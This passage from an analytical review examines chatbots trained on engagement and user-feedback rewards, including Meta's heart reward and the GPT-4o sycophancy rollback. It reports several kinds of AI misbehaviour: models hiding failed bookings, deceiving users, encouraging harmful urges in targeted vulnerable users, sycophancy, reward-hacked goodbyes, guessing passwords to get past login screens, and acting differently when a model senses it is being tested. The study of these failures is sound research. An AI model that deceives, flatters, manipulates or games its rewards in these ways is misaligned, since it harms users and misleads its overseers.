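The model that produced the longest conversations had the smallest effect on retention. Predicting retries barely lengthened conversations but brought back about twice as many additional users. Combining the labels increased retention the most, although its lead over retries alone is within the margin of error. These are relative changes, so if 10% of users would have returned anyway, a 30.3% increase would raise that to about 13%.

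A retry is more direct evidence of a user's judgement than continued conversation is, because the user has rejected a particular reply. A conversation may end for reasons unrelated to the last reply. If someone says they have to sleep and the chatbot wishes them good night, that reply is labelled a failure. A model trained on many such endings could learn to ask questions that keep the person awake instead.

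Irvine and colleagues also trained reward models on star ratings, which the app requested for 5% of replies. Users gave the top rating of four stars 84% of the time. A reward model that predicted whether a reply would earn at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%. One that predicted four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which could be due to chance, so avoiding bad replies seems to have mattered more than finding outstanding ones. Speed mattered too, as it did for SARA. Adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

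Retention is a useful check because none of the reward models was trained on it. But it still measures engagement, and people can return every day to something they would rather give up. The paper is also unfinished in places, with the placeholder "X%" instead of a result.

### Longer conversations with more refusals

Cohen and colleagues tested policies for conversations about animals with live users of Google Assistant. They took the reward from paid raters and used engagement only to evaluate the policies. Users had longer conversations with the best-performing version, but they also refused its suggestions much more often, for example by answering "no" when it offered to tell them about another animal.

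The other versions show that length and approval did not always rise together. All the changes below are relative to the existing system.

| Version | Length | Refusals | Thanks and praise | Negative feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer | +30% | +112% | +32% | −18% |
| Same, but kept closer to the existing policy | +3.6% | +75% | +42% | −7% |
| Same as the best, with a different language encoder | +23% | +178% | +9.7% | +8.6% |
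| Same encoder as the best, with a different learning method | +14% | +54% | −20% | +1% |

Of the four versions, the one that drew the most thanks lengthened conversations the least, and only slightly. In the last row, conversations became 14% longer while thanks fell by a fifth. Users thanked or scolded the system about a tenth as often as they responded in other ways, so the figures for thanks and scolding are less certain than those for length.

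Cohen and colleagues see the refusals as a side effect of a good strategy. The best performer ended 20% more of its turns with a question, which gave people more chances to say no. It also moved toward facts about animals, which led to richer conversations than animal sounds did. A user who turned down one animal often went on to choose another. This explanation fits the drop in negative feedback, at least for the best performer.

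Conversation length also depended partly on how the system scored its own replies. A conversation ended if the user told the system to stop, if the user changed the subject away from animals, or if the system gave its own next reply too low a score. A policy that overrated its replies would therefore have had longer conversations even if users were no more interested.

### Choosing a heart as the reward

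Users of Meta's AI chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used these hearts to train a language model with 70 billion parameters. They wanted a signal from the people who use the chatbot because paid annotators following guidelines may have different priorities.

Han and colleagues looked for a signal that was common enough to train on, clearly positive or negative, and related to long-term satisfaction. As a proxy for that satisfaction, they used whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They compared hearts, thumbs up and thumbs down, controlling for how much each person used the chatbot on the first day. A 10-point increase in the percentage of replies that received a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same increase for thumbs up was associated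 with 5% higher odds, and for thumbs down with 7% lower odds.

The relationship is weaker than it sounds because hearts are rare. Users gave them to about 0.1% of messages, so training could not come close to raising the rate by 10 percentage points. Even if hearts did cause people to stay and the relationship held at small scales, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.128%, the largest increase in the study, would improve the odds of staying by only about 0.02%. People who give hearts may also be those who already like the chatbot.

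The team trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Each example included up to ten turns of context. The team raised the share of examples with hearts to 10%, because the model would have had little to learn from if only one in a thousand had been positive. The model would score a reply that had received a heart higher than one that had not about 85% of the time.

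P[Love] was also good at comparing whole chatbots. Han and colleagues used it to score the replies of ten earlier versions to the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the change in heart reactions when those versions went live. However, none of the ten had been trained on P[Love], so the correlation doesn't show how reliable the score would be for a model trained to raise it.

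Reading the high-scoring replies showed that the model favored warm, encouraging messages and farewells, and was poor at telling true statements from false ones. It also tended to give low scores to justified refusals, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request. Filtering the training data hardly reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract it.

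### What the extra hearts cost

Han and colleagues trained three versions of the chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3). The weight on hearts was 0 for the baseline, 0.1 for the moderate version and 0.3 for the aggressive one. During training, the model generated four replies to each prompt and learned from the one with the highest reward, subject to a KL penalty. The researchers then randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

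| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in hearts from users | | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies to risky prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

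The increase in hearts is real but small in absolute terms. In a million replies, the baseline would get about 1,000 hearts, the moderate version 1,097 and the aggressive version 1,280. The 95% confidence interval for the moderate version's increase runs from less than 1% to nearly 19%. This interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, although one person can send many prompts and give many hearts.

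Helpfulness fell by about 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive one, by the paper's figures. These percentages are hard to interpret because the scale has no natural zero. The helpfulness model learned from pairs of replies, using a formula that turns a difference in scores into the probability that an annotator would prefer the higher-scoring reply:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−difference))

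If the published averages are on this scale, the 0.25 difference between the baseline and the aggressive version means that annotators would prefer a typical baseline reply about 56% of the time. Against the moderate version, they would prefer it about 52% of the time. The loss is noticeable but not drastic, and it is based on the model's estimate of annotators' opinions, not on users' opinions. Unsafe replies rose by more than a percentage point in both versions. The paper's summary says helpfulness and safety were maintained, which is too favorable a description of the aggressive version.

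The most obvious change was that both trained versions became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while the length of replies changed by no more than 2%. When a user thanked it, the baseline replied with a friendly "take care", while a version trained on hearts wished the person a day of joy, love and positivity. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a cheerful tone may be part of what people want. Such a tone can also mislead them. OpenAI withdrew a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after adding a reward based on users' thumbs up and down.

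### Goodbyes at the wrong time

People often give a heart as they leave, to end a conversation warmly. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The aggressive version learned this association but not when a goodbye makes sense. It began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" and sometimes said goodbye in every turn. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot wished them well and said goodbye. When another user said hello, the chatbot replied that it had been nice to chat.

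Han and colleagues call this reward hacking and report it only for the aggressive version. But the moderate version's use of "bye" also nearly tripled, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Fewer questions may be an improvement for someone who has the answer they need, but when a user has just said that their day is going badly, "What's on your mind?" may be the most useful part of the reply. One of the high-scoring example replies in the paper leaves that question out.

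The goodbyes probably accounted for few of the extra hearts. They appeared in about 2 more replies per hundred than in the baseline. If those replies were twice as likely as average to get a heart, they would have raised the total by about 2%, compared with the observed 28%. Most of the gain presumably came from the warmer tone. The model kept producing goodbyes because the reward model scored them highly, even though they annoyed some users and contributed little.

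Chai's label would have discouraged a chatbot from saying goodbye, because it counted a reply as a failure if no more messages followed. Meta's signal instead favored goodbyes, because people tend to send a heart reaction when they leave. Neither signal distinguishes appropriate goodbyes from inappropriate ones.

The way the rewards were combined may have made the problem worse. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply to a prompt from the hearts set did not also need a good helpfulness score. Han and colleagues suggest counting the hearts reward only when a reply is helpful enough. A goodbye would still earn reward at the end of a conversation but not in answer to "hello". They did not test this. Instead, they limited the problem by trying several weights and preferring the moderate one.

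### Fifteen generations of social chatbots

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a longer program of training on user conversations, covering 15 generations of language models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta repeatedly collected conversations, trained reward models to estimate engagement, and used supervised and reinforcement learning to produce the next model. Between July 2024 and April 2025, it tested new models on users for seven days at a time.

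Seven of the eight newly deployed models increased engagement over the baseline. The largest increases were 8.8% in breadth of engagement and 19.4% in depth. The models' success at following instructions also rose from 59.2% to 84.8%, and violations fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. These improvements make it unlikely that the engagement gains came only from tricks that kept people talking. They also make the effect of the engagement reward hard to isolate, because a chatbot that plays its character properly should be more engaging anyway.

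Seven days is a short test for a product that people may use for years. At Chai, the advantage of the better reward models kept growing over 30 days, and the model with the longest conversations was the weakest at bringing people back. A week-long test that gave most weight to how much people talk could reverse that ranking.

*Enhancing User Engagement in Socially-Driven Dialogue through Interactive LLM Alignments* (2025) argues for measuring engagement by the user's reaction after the interaction, provided that the reaction relates to the conversation's purpose. It studies emotional support and persuasion for good causes. The method explores how a conversation might continue after different replies, detects the user's engagement with rules and text matching, and trains the model to prefer replies that lead to stronger engagement. Under this definition, a conversation is not rewarded for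 length alone. But the result depends on whose purpose the designers choose, and in persuasion the purpose is initially the system's, not the user's.

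## How a system can learn to win the signal without serving the user

Meta's chatbot collected more hearts as its helpfulness score fell. The general argument that social rewards tend to produce results like this has four premises:

1. A social signal is a stand-in for what the user needs.
2. Some actions raise the signal without meeting the need.
3. Training finds such actions if they earn more reward than the alternatives.
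4. The people running the system may not notice.

If all four are true, a system can keep improving by its own measure while serving some users worse. People have raised serious objections to each, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### Is the user not the best judge?

Users are best placed to judge whether a conversation was good, and making them laugh is nearly the whole purpose of a joke-telling robot. Calling a user's own reaction a stand-in may therefore seem patronizing.

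People can only react to what they know at the time. Someone who is told that their flight is booked may give a thumbs up, then learn at the airport that the booking failed. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) give several reasons why feedback can mislead in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. People like to hear that they are right, the harm from bad advice often comes later, and users can't see everything the system does. A few may reward bad behavior on purpose.

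So the objection holds when the purpose of a conversation is enjoyment and users can tell at once whether they enjoyed it. It is much weaker for advice, facts and anything the system does that users can't see.

### Ways to raise a signal without earning it

Even when the reward signal differs from what the user needs, honest service is often the easiest way to get a good rating. Flattery annoys many people, and users find out when a system lies about a booking. This may be why training on satisfaction worked about as well as training on task success in simple telephone systems. But a system can still learn to win good ratings without serving the user if there are some exceptions, and these arise in several ways.

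A system can exploit errors in the model that measures the signal. One chatbot did this by asking endless questions, and another by saying goodbye to people who had just said hello. Neither pleased its users, so their ratings could have revealed the problem.

Sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or good advice, is harder to catch because the user is pleased. If a chatbot praises a weak business plan, the reward model and the user may both give it a high score, and only an independent judge of the plan would object.

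A system can also avoid complaints by talking users out of what they asked for. In one of Williams and colleagues' simulations, a booking assistant whose booking tool had failed learned to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. A user who drops the trip never discovers the failure. Similarly, a system rewarded for every extra turn could learn to talk people out of leaving.

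Finally, a system can change what the user wants. Williams and colleagues simulated users who were unsure whether to try something risky, such as online gambling. Those who tried it enjoyed it and gave higher ratings afterward, so the assistant learned to encourage unsure users to try it.

Everitt and colleagues (2021) distinguish exploiting a flaw in a reward from tampering, which means altering the process that produces the reward. Williams and colleagues call their own results "feedback gaming", which exploits a flaw, and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes, such as a change in someone's values. A companion chatbot would be tampering in this sense if it gradually made a lonely person lose interest in other people.

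### Why training can favor agreement

Training might seem unlikely to find these tactics, because developers usually start from a well-behaved model and add a KL penalty, and a policy can't learn to repeat a response it never produces.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this protection holds. As before, the ideal policy under a KL penalty weights each of the original model's replies by exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is the strength of the optimization (the inverse of the constant c in Jaques and colleagues' formula). Suppose that a user states a false belief and that the original model agrees with it with probability q. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) over agreeing replies, and m₀ the average over replies that correct the user. Training then changes the probability of agreement by

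q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / (q m₁ + (1 − q) m₀)

If the original model agrees 20% of the time, agreement earns 1 point, correction earns nothing and β is 1, the probability of agreement rises to 40%. If the original model agrees 0.1% of the time, it rises to just under 0.3%. So the objection is right about a model that almost never endorses falsehoods. For other models, the penalty limits how much training increases agreement with falsehoods but doesn't prevent the increase.

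Chai's method of showing the highest-scoring of four replies has a similar effect. If 20% of replies agreed with the user and agreeing replies always scored higher than corrections, the user would see an agreeing reply 59% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the four agrees.

Stronger training can reverse the direction of the change. Suppose that corrections always earn 1 point and agreeing replies earn nothing, except that the reward model mistakenly gives 8 points to one agreeing reply in a hundred. If the system initially agrees half the time, training with β at 0.3 lowers agreement to 45%, while β at 1 raises it to 92%. A trial with weak training could therefore miss a problem that appears in the full run.

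Whether rewards favor agreement depends on the data used to train them. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues analyzed a set of human preferences Anthropic collected and found that raters were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimizing a model against learned preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. Shapira and colleagues add that raters still preferred agreement after Sharma and colleagues controlled for truthfulness and other qualities.

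Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models have this bias. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, or had the user challenge the first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

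They also had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies made the model more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement, and less so on the others. Across all the prompts, a model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before.

A majority of raters preferring agreement isn't enough to create the bias. In the standard reward model, what counts is the average log-odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing reply. Suppose that an agreeing reply narrowly beats each of nine corrections, with 55% of raters preferring it, but only 5% prefer it to a tenth, excellent correction. The average is

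(9 × 0.20 − 2.94) / 10 = −0.11

so the corrections earn more on average. A few really good corrections in the data can outweigh a mild liking for agreement.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that no amount of preference data can remove sycophancy, because a choice between two replies doesn't record whether the rater found one better or only more agreeable. The measurements support the narrower claim that more data of the same kind would reproduce the same bias. Corrections already win on most prompts, so better data might help on the rest.

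Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because people who hold a false belief tend to like replies that share it. They haven't tested this, but if they are right, it is a reason against using thumbs and hearts as rewards, since those come from the person who wrote the prompt.

They also propose a remedy, which is to subtract λ points from the reward whenever the model endorses a false belief, where

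λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if that is negative. In the example that starts at 20%, λ is 1 point, which exactly cancels the advantage of agreeing and leaves the probability at 20%. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, this one stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced. But training needs a program that can recognize both false beliefs and agreement with them, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes, for example by endorsing a belief through what it leaves out. The proposal is so far theoretical, although Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

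### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and colleagues tested whether user feedback could teach a model worse behavior than agreeing with users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and put it in four simulated settings.

| Setting | Opening situations | The simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | 76,800 | Feels a harmful urge, such as to gamble or steal | To encourage the urge |
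| Booking | 12,800 | Wants a ticket, room or table, but the booking tool fails | To hide the failure or discourage the booking |
| Advice | 25,600 | Is unsure whether to try something risky | To play down the dangers |
| Politics | 12,800 | Hints at a political opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the opening situations, and a smaller language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if they had received a thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had received a thumbs down.

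They trained the model on these with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a method that makes approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely. KTO doesn't need to compare two replies to the same message, so it suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which users normally give to one reply at a time. The updated model then held new conversations, and the researchers repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

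Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In the therapy setting, the model sometimes not only approved of the user's urge but also advised them on how to act on it. The booking assistant told users that a failed booking had gone through, or kept asking for details as if nothing had happened. KTO has no special way to search for new tactics, so it had to build on small variations in replies that were mostly harmless at first. Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behavior.

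The simulated users rewarded harm, so one could object that the researchers built the result into the setup. The booking tool failed every time, and the users who took the risky option always had a good experience. The experiment can't show how often real people give such feedback, but it does show that prior safety training offers little protection when they do.

Williams and colleagues did not involve real users, partly because exposing people to some of these behaviors would have been unethical. They point to a study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead real evaluators about whether answers were correct.

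### When only two users in a hundred reward it

Most people with a gambling problem don't want a therapist who tells them to keep playing, but the majority's disapproval might not train this behavior away. For example, suppose that honest replies earn an average rating of 0.70 from everyone, while manipulative replies earn 1.0 from 2% of users and 0.3 from the rest.

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
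|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.3 | 0.314 |
| Manipulates only the 2% | 0.02 × 1.0 + 0.98 × 0.7 | 0.706 |

Manipulating only the people who reward it is the best of the three policies, although manipulating everyone is a bad one. The system doesn't need to be certain that a user is vulnerable. If it estimates the probability of this as v, the average reward for manipulation is 0.3 + 0.7v, which is more than 0.70 once v exceeds 57%.

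The gain of 0.006 is also very hard to detect. Companies commonly compare versions of a chatbot with an A/B test, which gives each version to a different group of users. If each rating is either good or bad, a test would need about 90,000 ratings per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. If the test did detect it, the manipulative version would look like an improvement.

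Williams and colleagues tested a mix of vulnerable and other users in their therapy setting. The model saw a short profile of each user, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. Only the vulnerable users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful urges. Even when they made up 2% of users, the model learned to encourage those urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

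In follow-up experiments, half the users were vulnerable and the profiles no longer mentioned gullibility. In one, vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model used this to tell them apart. It learned the harmful behavior faster than when the profile said the user was gullible, perhaps because that description had made it more careful at first. In another, nothing in the opening message distinguished the two groups, so the model could tell them apart only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% of those with others.

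Mistakes like these should become rarer as vulnerable users make up a smaller share of the population. With the ratings in the table and an even split between vulnerable and other users, a clue only has to raise the system's estimated probability that a user is vulnerable from 50% to 57% for manipulation to get a higher expected rating. When vulnerable users are 2% of the population, the clue has to be about 65 times as common among them as among everyone else. This makes targeting harder to learn, but a system that does learn it will give few other people reason to complain.

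### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by mixing examples from two public safety datasets into every round of training. This did little to reduce the harm, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. In the therapy setting, it made matters worse in one respect, because the model did better on public safety tests while still encouraging harmful urges.

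They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. They gave it a general description of harm, a list of principles or a five-point scale. In one version, they kept the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter let many of these conversations through, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see booking errors and that hiding them was deceptive. In the therapy and politics settings, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained.

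Public tests of sycophancy and toxicity didn't help much in finding the trained models either. Many scored about the same as the original model, and when only 2% of users in the therapy setting had been vulnerable, there was no difference. General tests contain few conversations with the particular people a model has learned to target. A language model that judged conversations like those used in training could recognize open encouragement of harm but often missed subtle steering, and outside evaluators usually don't have such conversations.

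Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable check on its motives. When the researchers let a trained therapy model write private notes before it replied, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although in some notes it also showed a willingness to deceive the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers had not used such notes in training, so rewarding harmful replies had apparently changed the model's reasoning too.

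### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company with hundreds of millions of users gets far more feedback than a laboratory does, which should help it notice quickly when its chatbot goes wrong. OpenAI noticed within days that GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, had gone wrong, but the model had done well in the company's tests before the launch.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

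OpenAI published two accounts. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The programmer Simon Willison had criticized this account as "relatively thin", but he compared the longer second one, published on May 2, to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and included more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is a real example of a social reward having too much weight, which can happen without anyone choosing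 a high weight.

The explanation is plausible but not proven. OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. It also noted that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, which fits Williams and colleagues' finding that models can treat users differently based on information about them.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests generally gave good results, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched it. An A/B test based on approval was poorly suited to settling whether the testers were right, because a flattering model is likely to do well on it.

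The company promised to:

- treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only testers' impressions
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing and improve its A/B tests
- let volunteers try some updates early
- announce even small changes to the model, with their known limitations

In the first account, it also promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with a failed booking, which the user eventually discovers, but it would help less with a pleasant falsehood that nobody corrects.

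The episode is evidence both for and against the claim that operators may not notice. OpenAI caught the change because the model flattered so many people that it was obvious. If it had flattered only a few, there would have been far fewer complaints.

### What developers reported in 2026

AI companies publish reports called system cards on how they tested a new model. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, the company's term for an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralizing tone. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 was also less sycophantic than its predecessors, but less warm than Mythos 5 and more of a wet blanket.

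Neither card shows that reducing sycophancy caused the change in tone, but training against sycophancy could easily have that effect by mistake. Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty that applies only when the user's belief is false. A cruder penalty on all agreement would also discourage a model from telling people that they are right.

The sycophancy score for Mythos 5.1 comes from about 4,100 sessions in which another model set up scenarios and often played the user. Mythos 5 judged the results. Such an audit covers many more situations than a single sycophancy test, but its average could still hide behavior that appears with only a few kinds of user.

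The same card describes a training problem, unrelated to flattery, that shows how developers can fail to notice what they reward. In some computer-use tasks, the model faced a login screen but had no password, and training favored attempts in which it guessed common passwords or got around the screen. Anthropic's staff discovered this by reading examples. They then found that about half of their computer-use tasks rewarded such tricks or left room for them, and temporarily removed those tasks from future training. The company had checked the tasks beforehand, but with older models that weren't capable enough to find all the tricks.

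OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a rule against encouraging exclusive or dependent relationships with users of any age. Encouraging such relationships is one way to discourage people from leaving, and a test of factual agreement would not detect it. GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding emotional reliance in difficult conversations with users under 18.

Models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them, which makes all of these scores harder to interpret. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that in 43% of the audit transcripts described in Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity suggested that it had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a substantive choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave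 little indication of how those choices would have differed outside a test, so a model with a low sycophancy score may still flatter people more in ordinary use than in tests.

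## Whether a pleased user is a well-served user

A social reward can measure the user's reaction inaccurately, but even an accurate one can train a system to serve people badly, because what pleases people sometimes differs from what helps them. How often that happens depends partly on what designers mean by serving someone.

### Four things a reward can aim at

Designers who want a system to be good for its users could reward the pleasure people feel during the conversation, the rating they give afterward, the judgement they would endorse later, or how their lives go. These often agree, as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and enjoys the dinner.

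A client who has missed three loan payments may like a debt adviser for telling them that nothing is wrong. A student may resent a tutor for making them redo every algebra problem they get wrong.

| | During the conversation | Rating afterward | Later judgement | How life goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt adviser | Relief | 5 stars | Anger, if the client learns what the delay cost | Fees and a larger debt |
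| Tutor | Frustration | 2 stars | Probably gratitude | The student can do algebra |

A system trained on users' relief or star ratings would learn to imitate the adviser. Later judgments favor the tutor, but they can also fail to reflect how well someone was served. The client may never learn that the lender would have accepted smaller payments at the start, and may keep recommending the adviser to friends. The student may pass the exam and still dislike the tutor ten years later.

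How a user's life goes matters most and is the hardest to measure. Designers would have to pick a substitute, such as debts, exam results or a well-being questionnaire, and wait months for the results. Most of the rewards in earlier sections are for pleasing the user in the moment or getting a good rating, because designers can measure those at once.

### The case for trusting the rating

A user's rating is a good guide to whether a system served them well if they know their own interests, their rating reflects that knowledge, nothing important happens after they give it, and the system does not change how they judge. A restaurant search nearly meets these conditions, because the caller knows what they want to eat and the main thing they don't know when they rate the system is whether the food is good.

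The best argument for ratings in harder cases is autonomy. A company that overrules its users' ratings has to decide what is good for millions of strangers, and a person is entitled to sympathy one day and a plan the next. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found that people dealing with trauma, mental health problems or isolation often deliberately seek out an affirming chatbot. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analyzed teen-relevant Reddit posts in which users described comfort and a chance to rehearse difficult relationships, along with dependence and neglected schoolwork.

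*Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 Americans who used general chatbots for emotional support, and eight people also kept a diary for four weeks. Participants valued help that was immediate, cheap and free of judgement, and that made it easier to put feelings into words. Some had given up therapy because they couldn't afford it, so a sterner chatbot might have left them with less help.

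Rapport can also help people reach other goals. Vecchione and colleagues note that the therapeutic alliance, the working bond between therapist and client, is among the most reliable predictors of whether clients stay in treatment and improve. Teaching probably depends on goodwill in a similar way, since a tutor whom a student resents can help only as long as the student keeps coming. A reward that ignored how people feel could therefore also serve them badly.

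A strong therapeutic alliance predicts improvement in clients whose therapists are already trying to treat them. These therapists use clinical judgement, answer to a profession, and challenge habits that keep the client unwell. Rewarding a dialog system only for its bond with the user removes these conditions, so a strong bond may no longer be a sign that the user is being helped.

The interviews also make it harder to treat continued use as approval. One participant, who had nobody else to talk to, wished they did not rely mainly on a bot to talk through their feelings. Such a person may return every day and give high ratings, but they are comparing the bot with having no one rather than with a friend or a therapist.

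### Advice that takes the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice on personal quarrels, which the people receiving it may be poorly placed to rate. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer of every post had, but the models endorsed the writer's behavior 51% of the time on average.

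The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in disputes like these and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. The table shows how the endorsing chatbot changed people's answers in the third experiment, on scales from 1 to 7.

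| Question | Difference |
|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +1.03 |
| Would I apologize or make amends? | −0.49 |
| How good were the replies? | +0.46 |
| Would I use this chatbot again? | +0.61 |

In the imagined disputes, the effects on feeling right and making amends were two to three times as large in one experiment and somewhat smaller in the other. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who got disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got endorsing ones.

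Participants therefore rated the endorsing models more highly and were more willing to return to them, but were less willing to repair a relationship. They often described these models as objective, fair or honest, so they don't seem to have knowingly chosen comfort over good advice. Neither telling people that a reply came from an AI nor replacing its warm, human-sounding style with a neutral one reduced its influence on their judgement of the dispute. The style result suggests that the harm came from the agreement rather than the friendliness.

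The experiments compared a chatbot that endorsed users' behavior with one that disapproved of it. They had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from the disapproval. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been at fault, and a blameless person has little reason to apologize. The researchers measured intentions shortly after the conversation and did not track what happened to the friendships and marriages afterward. Stanford (2026) reports Cheng's worry that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, but a single conversation can't show whether they do.

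In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter from Meng in *Science*, Cheng's team acknowledged that the right human comparison for judging how much an AI should agree with users depends on the AI's social role. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and they expect different amounts of agreement from each. A debt adviser, for example, should agree less readily than a supportive friend.

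### People who dislike flattery

Many users find flattery irritating. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 in a large Reddit community for ChatGPT users. People complained about answers that opened by praising the question. Some tested the chatbot by pitching business ideas they knew to be weak, and it approved of them. Others put the same question to a rival chatbot and got criticism instead of praise.

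About 9.5% of the discussion expressed serious concern, by a rough count based on word lists. That figure doesn't measure how common dislike of flattery is among users in general, because the researchers searched for posts with words related to flattery, and people who never notice it don't post about it.

In a choice experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabeled versions of a chatbot: one that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% of participants picked the affirming version. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice.

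The Reddit users disliked flattery they recognized, while many of Cheng's participants mistook agreement for fairness. If this difference holds generally, training on ratings would tend to remove gushing praise but keep the less obvious tendency to take the user's side, because users can't give lower ratings for behavior they don't notice.

### Weeks of a friendly chatbot

A single conversation can't show whether a user would give it the same rating a month later. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

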